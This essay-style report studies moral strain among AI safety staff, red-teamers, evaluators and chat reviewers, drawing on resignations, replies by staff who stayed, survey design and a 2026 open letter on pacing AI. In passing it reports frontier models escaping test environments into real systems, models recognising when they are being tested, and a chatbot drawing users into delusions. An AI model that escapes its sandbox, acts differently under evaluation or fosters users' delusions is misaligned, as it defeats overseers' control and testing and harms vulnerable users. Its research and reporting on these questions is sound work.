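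Pendse and colleagues base their account of lasting harm on interviews by Zhang and colleagues, in which red-teamers reported moral injury, persistent guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. The better they were at the job, the worse they felt about themselves. Anthropic measured the well-being of red-teamers in one of its own studies and found that they felt positive about their tasks. Both results could be right, because the content, hours and terms of employment vary a great deal. Many red-teamers are contractors with no health benefits and little say over what they work on.

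Even where a red-teamer's distress is moral injury, it has a different source from the evaluator's. A red-teamer may be sickened by what she typed, but she can still admire her company and be proud of her work, since each flaw she finds may prevent some harm. The evaluator is troubled because she signed a form saying that the testing was enough. Most of the remedies in the paper suit the red-teamer's problem, such as using a separate account for attacks, stepping out of the role with a fixed ritual at the end of a session, or rotating between kinds of content. These measures would not give the evaluator five more weeks for testing.

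One proposal would help her, however. Pendse and colleagues point out that nondisclosure agreements typically cover the weaknesses that red-teamers find, but may not cover how the work made them feel. They suggest that testers from different companies could meet and talk about their feelings without mentioning the weaknesses. The evaluator could tell such a group that she had signed something she was ashamed of and leave out the model, the date and the nine days. That might be enough for someone to respond to her self-blame.

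### Reading the chats too late

One group of staff at frontier companies deals with harm that is already happening. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says the company sends conversations from users it detects planning to hurt others to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban accounts. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, an article on the Pulitzer Center's website, describes a tiny group that reads through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. It opens with Sarah, who used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living.

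The reviewers face at least three kinds of strain. Reading about violence and abuse all day is distressing, as it is for content moderators. There is too much to read, which is exhausting. And some of the people in the chats may already have been harmed by the time anyone reads the conversations. Only this last strain is moral, and it fits "failing to prevent" in the 2009 definition of a potentially morally injurious event better than anything in the evaluator's story does.

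The second and third kinds are hard to separate here, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the company's filters flag 1,000 worrying chats a day and the team can read 800. The backlog grows by 200 a day, so after a month it holds 6,000 chats, more than a week's reading. If the reviewers then take the oldest chats first, every warning is at least a week old when they read it. If they take the newest first, they never read thousands of the older ones. Working a tenth longer each day only slows the growth to 120. Time off would relieve a reviewer's tiredness but add to the backlog, and whatever she does, some messages go unread and she knows roughly how many.

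Whether this injures a reviewer depends on whom she holds responsible. If she blames the managers who set the team's size, her trouble resembles Shay's betrayal. If she dwells on the one chat she skipped, it is closer to the sniper's. The article is good evidence that the situation exists, but it doesn't measure how many reviewers react in either way.

Other OpenAI staff were in a less clear-cut position. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts how the chatbot drew some users into delusions for weeks or months. At the time, the company's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search chats for signs of self-harm or mental distress. Its safety researchers had studied heavy users and considered prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. According to the MIT Media Lab's copy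 of the article, they weren't sure how hard to push the product team. Three employees said some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The company dropped the idea and returned to it months later, after reports that some users had suffered badly.

This is the closest recorded case to the evaluator's in which the outcome is known. The researchers had an easy precaution and inconclusive evidence, and their colleagues' doubts about a small study were not unreasonable. Nobody knows how many users a reminder would have helped. A researcher who now thinks she should have pushed harder may be feeling what Williams called agent-regret, or she may be right. The published account doesn't describe how any of the researchers felt.

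### Leave and counselling

On 22 September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models from outside the companies, had taken leave or seen counsellors because of psychological difficulties. Lee Won-ji (2026), in *Are we making a monster?*, a summary for the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, reports the reasons given by four people familiar with the matter. These included the intense testing before each new model's release and the technology's steep gains in ability and faster spread than staff had expected.

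The first of these is workload and the second is mostly fear, and neither is guilt. The institute's staff don't work for a company that trains the models, so they can't feel complicit in the way an OpenAI employee can, though they might blame themselves for missing a danger or failing to get a release postponed. Their experience shows that someone can break down over frontier AI without any of the conflicts of loyalty usually discussed in this subject. "Several" is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people the institute employs and how many civil servants in other demanding jobs take similar leave.

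The *Financial Times* also described strain at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Moral strain is possible there, but the people who say they are anxious and burnt out haven't said why.

### The missing survey

Some companies already survey their staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored companies' published safety rules, singled out xAI's for mentioning employee surveys. Those surveys cover what staff expect AI to be able to do, not whether they trust the people in charge. An employer could easily add questions about trust but would struggle to get honest answers.

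A good study would need comparison groups that separate overwork, fear and complicity. The earlier proposal does only part of this by comparing safety staff with other engineers at the same company and asking both about exhaustion and fear of AI. Government evaluators are the obvious group to add, because they know the same dangers and work to the same launch dates, but their employer doesn't build the models. The last column below gives invented average scores on the Moral Injury Outcome Scale, which runs from 0 to 56.

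| Group | Knows the dangers in detail | Works to launch dates | Employer trains the models | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at frontier companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18 |
| Government evaluators | Yes | Yes | No | 14 |
| University safety researchers | Yes | Rarely | No | 11 |
| Other engineers at frontier companies | Less often | Yes | Yes | 10 |

With these results, launch dates would account for about three points (14 against 11) and working for a company that trains the models for about four (18 against 14). If government evaluators also scored 18, the employer would seem to make no difference, and talk of complicity would look misplaced. The groups would differ in other ways too, since some people may choose government work to avoid feeling complicit, which would make the companies look less harmful to their staff than they are.

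Scores on this scale had a standard deviation of around 13 points in the American sample. The study would need roughly 170 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a four-point gap. One government institute may not have that many evaluators willing to answer, so the researchers would probably have to recruit in several countries. They should also report answers about betrayal by leaders separately, since an average can hide them.

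In a survey of safety staff, refusals would be a bigger problem than sample size. Suppose the companies employ 1,000 safety staff, 400 respond, and 29 of those score above a cut-off for serious moral injury, which is the 7.3 per cent rate that Griffin and colleagues found in health workers. If the other 600 are half as likely to be injured, the true rate is 5.1 per cent. If they are twice as likely, because the most troubled people are afraid to answer, it is 11.7 per cent. Researchers could narrow that range by persuading a random sample of the refusers to answer three questions, or by tracking down people who have left, but not by recruiting another thousand volunteers elsewhere.

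*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a survey of computer science students looking for jobs in Canada and the United States, includes a question that could be adapted for safety staff. It concerns a company whose products damage people's mental health. Students can say that they have no concern, that they would avoid only the teams known to do the damage directly, that they would also avoid teams that may do it, or that they would refuse to apply to any such company. They give one answer for their own view and one for what they think their field's view is. For safety staff, the company could be one that takes reckless risks. If most of them privately objected but thought their colleagues did not, that would help to explain why so few speak up.

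Beri (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, found that only four of the 30 whistleblowers (13 per cent) had reported anonymously. Between 43 and 57 per cent damaged their careers, and four received death threats. Many had doubted that anyone would act on what they said. The low rate of anonymous reporting doesn't mean that anonymity is unimportant, because known cases leave out people who kept quiet, and some of them may have been willing to report only anonymously. A survey should therefore ask staff whether they would report a danger under their own name and whether they would if nobody could identify them, with separate answers for reporting to a manager, the board and a regulator.

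Removing names would not keep the answers anonymous, because only one person may be an evaluator who joined in 2024 and signed off a particular launch. The researchers would have to ask only for broad categories, publish no result for a group of fewer than about twenty, and never name a company. If an American university held the data, the National Institutes of Health could issue a certificate of confidentiality, which lets researchers refuse most legal demands for information that identifies participants. The companies could help by promising in writing that answering does not breach anyone's confidentiality obligation.

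For the most dangerous questions, such as "Have you ever approved a release that you believed was unsafe?", a method called randomised response protects people even from the researchers. Each participant privately rolls a die. On a 1 she answers yes whatever the truth is, on a 6 she answers no, and on anything else she answers honestly. Nobody who sees a "yes" knows whether it is a confession. If 30 per cent of the group say yes, the researchers subtract the sixth who were forced to and divide by the two-thirds who answered honestly:

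**(0.30 − 0.167) / 0.667 = 0.20**

About 20 per cent of respondents have approved a release they believed was unsafe, and only about 56 per cent of "yes" answers are true. With 400 respondents, the method's margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, compared with 4 for a direct question. It also doesn't identify which individuals approved such a release, so the researchers could not use it to find out whether those people were the ones who now could not sleep.

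## What people who resigned said

Without such a survey, the most direct accounts of moral strain at frontier companies come from people who left and explained why in public posts, letters and interviews. A resignation post is good evidence of what its writer wanted people to know at the time, weaker evidence of why they left, and weaker still of how they felt.

The table covers nine resignations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The last column classifies what each person said by the four sources of strain in the evaluator's story. The classification is based only on their words, and they may have felt something else.

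| Who left, and when | Role | Stated reason | What they gave up | Strain the words express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, OpenAI, February 2024 | Safety researcher | Lost faith that the company would decide responsibly about very powerful AI | His job after three years | Taking part, which he wanted to avoid |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance researcher | Lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly | His job and, until OpenAI backed down, a secure claim to his equity | Taking part; enforced silence |
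| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Joint head of research on controlling superintelligence | Leaders put products before safety | Leadership of his team | Betrayal by leaders; failing to prevent |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Policy adviser | Wanted independence and freedom to publish | His job after six years | Enforced silence, in a mild form |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI, November 2024 | Safety researcher, including on dangerous capabilities | Gave no single reason, but was frightened by the pace | His job after four years | None of the four; fear |
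| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Head of safeguards research | A world "in peril" and the difficulty of living by one's values | His job after more than two years | Taking part, faintly |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Researcher on how models were built and priced | Advertising in ChatGPT | Her job after two years | Disappointment with leaders |
| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind, July 2026 | Safety researcher | A military contract without the limits he wanted | His job | Failing to prevent; betrayal by leaders |
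| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher | Two companies racing towards superintelligence | His job and shares that had not vested | Taking part, which he wanted to stop |

None of the nine gave guilt as the reason for leaving. Most accused a company of something, and a few included themselves in the accusation.

### Complaints about leaders

Leike and Ilya Sutskever had run OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence since the company created it in 2023. After resigning, Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

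OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time, and insiders told reporters that the team never got it. If they were right, the promise resembles the one the head of research made to the evaluator, and Leike's complaint is close to what Jonathan Shay meant by betrayal. But Leike's posts are about the company's priorities, and he didn't say he regretted his own work. By the end of the month he had joined Anthropic, which also trains frontier models, so he objected to OpenAI's behavior rather than to training such models.

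Hitzig had a milder complaint. She announced her resignation in the *New York Times* in the week that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. People tell the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she argued that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knows how to prevent. BBC News quotes her fear that an "erosion of OpenAI's own principles to maximise engagement" might already have begun. She wrote that she didn't consider advertising immoral in itself, and she proposed other ways of paying for the service or overseeing it. Her argument is about policy, but she also thought the company had stopped asking the questions she had joined to work on, which is a disappointment rather than a broken promise.

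Turner's account shows the most hurt. Google had signed a contract letting the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful purpose, without specific limits on autonomous weapons or surveillance (OECD, *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal*, 2026). In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, written as turntrout, he said the company had broken its founding promise. DeepMind's founders had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling to Google in 2014.

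Before he resigned, Turner campaigned for Google to change course. He began after agents of the US Department of Homeland Security killed two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the department's suppliers. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he reasoned that the company would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit but might listen if ten stars, or perhaps only one, threatened to. He approached Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and thirtieth employee, who had publicly criticised the immigration agency. At Dean's suggestion, he emailed the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. Turner widened his campaign to cover military AI as the Pentagon pressed AI companies to drop their restrictions, but it failed.

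Turner's reasoning about stars resembles Glover's about Bertrand Russell. Turner judged that his own resignation would not sway the company, so he looked for someone whose threat to resign might. In Hirschman's terms, he used voice for months and then exit, but only someone else's threat to resign could have given his voice force.

In 2025, Google revised its published AI principles and dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, announced the change and later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner wrote in Transformer, an online publication about AI, that he pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel and that many colleagues said they were disappointed. But what hurt most, he said, was "watching AI ethics leaders do nothing." Most of those leaders probably had no authority over him, so his injury fits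 Litz's category of trust violation better than Shay's betrayal by someone in authority.

Turner also failed to prevent the deal, but he spent months trying, so he has less to blame himself for than someone who said nothing. Under the 2009 model, that should make shame less likely and anger more likely. None of this shows that he was injured, and his judgement of the contract is open to dispute. Someone who thinks an elected government should decide how its armed forces use AI within the law would see the deal as a supplier declining to overrule its customer.

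Other departures from Google were less clearly about conscience. In June 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, were leaving for those two rivals. Moving from one frontier company to another doesn't indicate an objection to frontier AI. Axios wrote in September that researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety after years in the job, but didn't name them.

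### Complaints that include the writer

Kokotajlo told his team in April 2024 that he had lost confidence in OpenAI to behave responsibly as its systems approached human abilities. He wrote of his concern that "we are rushing forward regardless and rationalizing our actions". The "we" is unusual among these statements because he was accusing a group that included himself, not just the leadership. That comes close to complicity in Kutz's sense. It is less than a confession, though, because people often say "we" of an employer out of habit, and he never said what he had done himself.

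Saunders, who spent three years at OpenAI, told a podcast in July 2024 that he used to ask himself whether the company was more like the Apollo programme or the *Titanic*. He decided it was more like the *Titanic* and resigned because he did not want to end up working for the *Titanic*. He was refusing to take part in a future disaster. Someone who leaves before a disaster has nothing to feel guilty about if he warns people, and Saunders did so in the open letter on the right to warn and later before a Senate subcommittee.

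Sharma's letter is harder to classify. He had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, and he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" in himself, in society and in the company. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes his line that staff there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma doesn't say in the letter what anyone set aside. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reported that he was also proud of his work and had achieved all he had hoped to at the company.

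Sharma said he was proud of his work, which someone ashamed of it would hardly say, although his lines about values could be read as evidence of moral injury. He described a peril that came from many connected crises, not just from AI. Gizmodo was sceptical and followed his footnote on these crises to a book subtitled "Forty-Two Propositions on CosmoErotic Humanism". Sharma planned to study poetry. He may have left partly for moral reasons and partly because he wanted a different life, but he didn't say how much each mattered.

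### Silence and fear

Only two of the nine made restrictions on speech a main theme. Kokotajlo had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Brundage, who advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for very powerful AI, wanted to publish more than the company allowed. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and had helped write the company's rules, but they had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased, since it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day.

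The experiments on assigned roles support that second reason, although people who leave face other pressures. Brundage described a limit on his usefulness. He did not say the company had forced him to hide anything wrong, the condition that would make silence a moral burden for the evaluator.

Adler's work at OpenAI included testing for dangerous capabilities, so his job was the closest of the nine to the evaluator's. Two months after leaving, he posted that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development and wondered whether humanity would survive long enough for him to raise a family or need a pension. He added that even a company that wanted to be careful could face rivals who cut corners. He wrote as someone who shared the danger and did not say he had caused it. Someone who had never worked in AI could have written most of the post, so his old job is not a reason to count it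 as evidence of complicity.

### Jacob Coxon

The resignation that reached the most people came from someone who was not on the safety staff. Coxon, who was 27, did pretraining research, which makes models more capable. On the evening of 8 September 2026 he posted seven messages on X saying that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. He had spent most of that time at OpenAI, and told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months. According to paddo, the Daily Caller dated his arrival to July, which would mean ten weeks at most, and some critics said six. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) called him "relatively junior".

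In his first message, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that can improve itself. OpenAI's staff, he wrote, had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", as Nolan reported. Anthropic's staff, he wrote, understood the stakes but believed that they had to build such AI first because nobody else would be careful. He left Anthropic over this argument, which is the usual reason for joining it. He also wrote that executives toned down their language for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

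He also wrote that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" and that slowing down might require costly measures, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he called on other staff to rethink their work. Several of his former colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he said about the danger.

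Coxon told Axios the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. His charge that the company was acting irresponsibly was about the race itself, which he thought was irresponsible even for a company that followed all its own rules.

The difference matters for any claim of moral injury. The evaluator can point to a form, a date and a broken promise, but Coxon described no particular event. He objected to a practice that he had contributed to at two companies. Queally (2026), citing Coxon's interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that he "doesn't want to participate" in it any longer. Taking part is one of the four sources of strain, and this is the clearest statement about it in the nine cases, but it concerns what he would do next. In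 his accusations he wrote mostly about what "they" were doing rather than what "we" were doing.

Coxon told Axios that he left because of the pressure to win combined with the growing difficulty of monitoring the models. Models now recognise when someone is testing them, which he called "a daily fact of working with these AIs". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) notes that models from both companies had broken out of their testing environments that summer and got into real computer systems. Coxon thought that colleagues' fear of rivals sometimes went too far, and that "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" helped to justify pushing ahead. If he was right, the race argument is weaker than its supporters think, because it depends on rivals being more reckless. But four months is a short time to judge how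 well founded a company's fears are, and he could not have seen inside the Chinese companies.

Anthropic staff must stay six months before any shares vest, so by his own account Coxon left two months too early to get any. Axios doesn't report what they were worth. If he had a $1.2 million grant vesting evenly over four years, like the researcher in the earlier example, staying from September to November would have secured 6/48 of it, or $150,000. He would still have given up the other $1,050,000 by resigning in November, because on these invented figures it required three and a half more years of work that he no longer wanted to do.

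He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This counters the criticism that talk of extinction is a way to advertise how powerful a company's product is. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might gain if customers left Anthropic. But he had accused both companies, and a ban on improving models would hurt OpenAI too, so his stake gave him more reason to keep quiet than to speak. The money he lost is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that his estimate of the danger is accurate.

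### Who writes, and for whom

The nine chose to explain themselves, unlike most people who leave a job. Suppose 150 safety staff leave frontier companies in a year, ten post their reasons, and four of those ten express moral strain. The rate among leavers could then be anywhere from under 3 per cent (4 in 150), if none of the other 140 felt any strain, to 96 per cent (144 in 150), if all of them did. Reading the ten posts more closely would not narrow that range or provide any evidence about people who stayed.

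Press coverage further narrows which accounts become widely known. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated resignation or mass statement since 2023, and "notable" depends on how many people notice. By paddo's figures, Coxon's first message had 169 million views within five days, against 6 million for Leike's thread and about 1 million for Sharma's letter. These numbers measure the response to the posts, not how strongly the writers felt. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) found in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and that company chief executives' calls for a slowdown increased it further.

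Reporters also tend to present separate resignations as a trend. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described the people who left OpenAI and Anthropic that week as researchers who had built safety guardrails. That is a fair summary of Sharma's role, but it could lead a reader to think that Hitzig left over catastrophic risk. Counting departures over advertising, a military contract and fear of extinction together as "safety resignations" shows that people are unhappy but gives very little information about why.

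The contrast between Coxon's account and Turner's may reflect what each man chose to publish rather than what he went through. The *Wall Street Journal* published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and paddo infers that he had agreed a time with the newspaper. This is a normal way to release news and doesn't make him insincere, but it does mean that he had planned what to say. A person who wants lawmakers to act will write about the danger and the remedy, and may leave out his own guilt because it would distract readers or give opponents something to use against him. Turner wrote at much greater length about what he had done and felt, so his account contains more to interpret.

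Silence is even harder to interpret than criticism. Sutskever, who led the same team as Leike, left OpenAI in the same week and wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AI. He may have believed it, or he may have been polite to people he had worked with for years. Because of OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, outsiders could not take any departing employee's friendly farewell at face value. The same is true today of anyone whose exit agreement outsiders have not seen. A critical letter at least shows that its writer felt free to criticise, though he may still have had to omit confidential details that would have strengthened his case.

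### Afterwards

Most public information about these people's later lives concerns their work. Leike continued studying alignment at Anthropic. Kokotajlo founded a small research group and helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. Brundage and Adler write about AI policy. They have all kept working on the problem that troubled them, which could be out of conscience, interest or both. Their ability to work is some evidence against serious impairment, which is Litz's test, but people can work well and still be distressed.

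Coxon's interviews came out within days of his resignation. Even if he had expressed relief or regret in them, that would be weak evidence of how he will feel in a year, when the attention has gone. Researchers would have to survey people before and after they leave a company to find out whether leaving eases the strain.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, never worked as safety staff, but his later interviews are revealing. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. He told the *New York Times* that he partly regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with the replaceability argument that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't, which he called "the normal excuse".

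After winning the Nobel Prize in physics in October 2024, Hinton described his regret more exactly. He distinguished guilty regret, over doing something one knew was wrong at the time, from regret over something one would do again in the same circumstances but that may turn out badly. He said he had only the second kind. This is close to Williams's agent-regret, and it doesn't fit moral injury well, because Hinton did not think he had violated his beliefs when he did the work. Safety staff who feared catastrophe before they took the job may find the distinction harder to apply to themselves.

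## What people who stay say

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, some of his colleagues publicly agreed with him and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, began a reply with "Jacob is correct here" and gave his estimate of the chance of extinction. He added that he believed the company was "trying its best", as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

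Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote a longer reply in a personal capacity. He said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years, and that senior employees tend to worry most. He said developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would abuse the technology or build it less safely. According to Marks, their methods can nudge a model towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align it, and insofar as they have a plan, it is to make models good enough at alignment to align their successors. He stays because he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely.

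Marks put money first among the reasons developers in general continue, though people making excuses for their industry usually leave it out. He did not say whether it was one of his own motives.

Stanciuc saw a trap in this exchange rather than hypocrisy, since the race argument keeps people working despite their belief in the danger. On this reading, Coxon decided that the argument was not a good enough reason to stay, and Hubinger decided that it was. This reading goes further than Hubinger's post, in which he vouched for the company's effort but did not explain why he stays.

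Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also sided with Coxon on the danger. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," he said, then published a plan to keep building, according to paddo. At OpenAI, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned a day before Coxon's post that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI, and he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, *The Philadelphia Inquirer* reported. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote a few hours before Coxon's resignation that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

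### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Ten months earlier, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (not the Carlsmith of the peg-turning experiment) had written a much fuller defence of taking such a job. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and led its team studying how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he explained why he was about to help write the document describing how Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to think and behave.

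He concludes only that the job may be the best way he can help the arrival of advanced AI go well, and that this is plausible enough to make the job worth trying.

He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier company can study frightening behaviour in its own newest models, set an example of careful testing and give governments credible evidence of danger, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He weighs this against its part in speeding up the race. He feels worse about an imagined world without Anthropic, though he notes that a fair comparison would include what its staff would be doing instead. He is less sure than he would like, and he distrusts arguments that rely on Anthropic doing the right thing when doing so would cripple the business.

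He then argues that his decision does not depend on the answer. By default, an employee strengthens whatever the organisation is doing, so joining a harmful one does harm. But one person's work can have the opposite effect. He knows safety-minded people at institutions he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to do net harm, and he believes they are right to be there.

Carlsmith also considers whether the job itself, writing instructions for AI models, is valuable. He gives some weight to the objection that an AI that destroyed humanity would probably be disobeying its instructions, so better ones might not prevent this. He replies that a model could also do great harm while obeying, as King Midas suffered from getting exactly what he asked for, and that instructions affect whether powerful people can misuse a model.

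He answers several objections to safety-minded people joining AI companies, and concedes something to each:

| Objection | His reply | What he concedes |
|---|---|---|
| They should push for limits on AI from outside | Limits buy time for safety research, which somebody has to do, and companies can support limits too | Limits of some kind are extremely important |
| Anthropic already has too many of them | His particular job is better done there | The concern is real, and he is adding to it |
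| The company will restrict what he says | By agreement, it must approve only what he writes about his work there | Informal pressure and confidential information remain |
| The company will change what he thinks | He published his main views before joining and will keep in touch with people who see things differently | He won't promise never to be persuaded |
| Money will bias him | He will try to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave, or to see his shares lose value | Some risk remains |
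| His presence will make the company look safer than it is | He wrote the essay to show how far his endorsement goes | Some false reassurance may be unavoidable |

He agrees with his critics on nearly everything about the danger. He thinks there is at least a one in ten chance that this technology will destroy humanity's future, and a serious chance that Anthropic will cause or help to cause that. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan for aligning superintelligence, which he sums up as getting lucky or getting AIs to solve the problem. He does not think the medical and economic benefits justify building superintelligence now. In his view, only the prospect that someone else will build it anyway could justify trying, and in a wiser world nobody would let any company try.

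So Carlsmith's case rests on the race argument, which faces an unusual objection. The race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by pressing ahead but both would be better off if both held back. Some decision theorists think people in this position should act as they would want everyone like them to act, which would mean Anthropic should stop. Carlsmith replies that this applies only to companies whose reasoning is similar enough that their choices are correlated, and that some competitors seem ready to press ahead whatever anyone else does.

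Greg Colbourn, a reader, commented that Carlsmith seemed to be "tying himself in knots to justify taking the job". Richard Yetter Chappell thought it more likely that Colbourn and Carlsmith disagreed about how strong the objections were, and added that he had no personal stake in the matter. Colbourn later made a better point, complaining that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working against the companies as a lobbyist or diplomat for an international treaty. Carlsmith did discuss working for limits from outside the companies, but he chose not to publish his thinking about what else he could do with his own time, so readers can't check the comparison that he says matters most to his decision.

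### Reasons given in private

People may leave unflattering reasons out of a signed statement. The journalist Jasmine Sun told Qureshi about her off-the-record interviews with frontier researchers, in which she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all of them had no idea, and they doubted that there would be many jobs left. Besides optimism and the belief that the technology will arrive anyway, she found that some wanted to secure their own future before a "permanent underclass" forms, a reason that neither Carlsmith nor Marks gives.

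Sun also met influential people in AI who were indifferent to whether humans stay in charge, or preferred that they didn't, though she doesn't think this view is common in the companies. Someone who held it could build superintelligence without violating their own beliefs. She said opponents of regulation in Silicon Valley have turned "doomer" into a slur, so a worried employee may lose status by speaking up. She thought technical safety work was better protected from this.

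These interviews are probably more candid than public posts, but nobody else can check them. They also cover researchers of all kinds, and Sun described them in early June 2026, before models escaped from their test environments that summer.

### The July letter

In late July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment, employees of several companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. In the text reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask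 anyone to slow down yet.

The copy saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) on 28 July has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. By early August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Mowshowitz quotes an early count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google had signed. The signatories included a recruiter and an account executive, and many gave no job title, so nobody can work out from the list what share of safety staff signed.

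More than three-quarters of those on the saved list gave their names. Two years earlier, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the open letter on the right to warn had stayed anonymous. That letter demanded changes from their employer, whereas signing this one carried much less risk, since Amodei signed it and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees and leaders were together asking a third party to restrain them all, so this was not quite voice in Hirschman's sense.

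Seventy signatories on the saved list left public comments. Most wrote about speed and competition, and none expressed guilt about their own work, although people are unlikely to do so in a petition. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who works in operations at Anthropic, called building things smarter than humans without knowing how to keep them under control "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz of Google was worried that the company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now "kind of" wishes it were harder.

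Some critics said the signatories were hyping their products or trying to get rules that favour their employers. Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, answered them in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026). He signed because he agreed with the statement, and he believed everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He suspected that critics look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if insiders really thought things were this serious. He wrote that he and other insiders do think so, and that it is disturbing.

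The statement can be sincere without being frank. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, objected that the text was too mild. He argued that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would kill its users, someone would close it, and the engineers would not begin by praising the better commutes it could bring. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and correct, because it let people with different views sign. It also means that a signature shows little about how much danger the signer sees. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed but said he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.

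Altman said the day after publication that he had discussed pacing with White House officials. On 4 September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Nolan reported that the growing concern was part of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. The escapes were probably the stronger reason. OpenAI had started training a more powerful model by the end of August. Coxon had also signed, and he resigned six weeks later.

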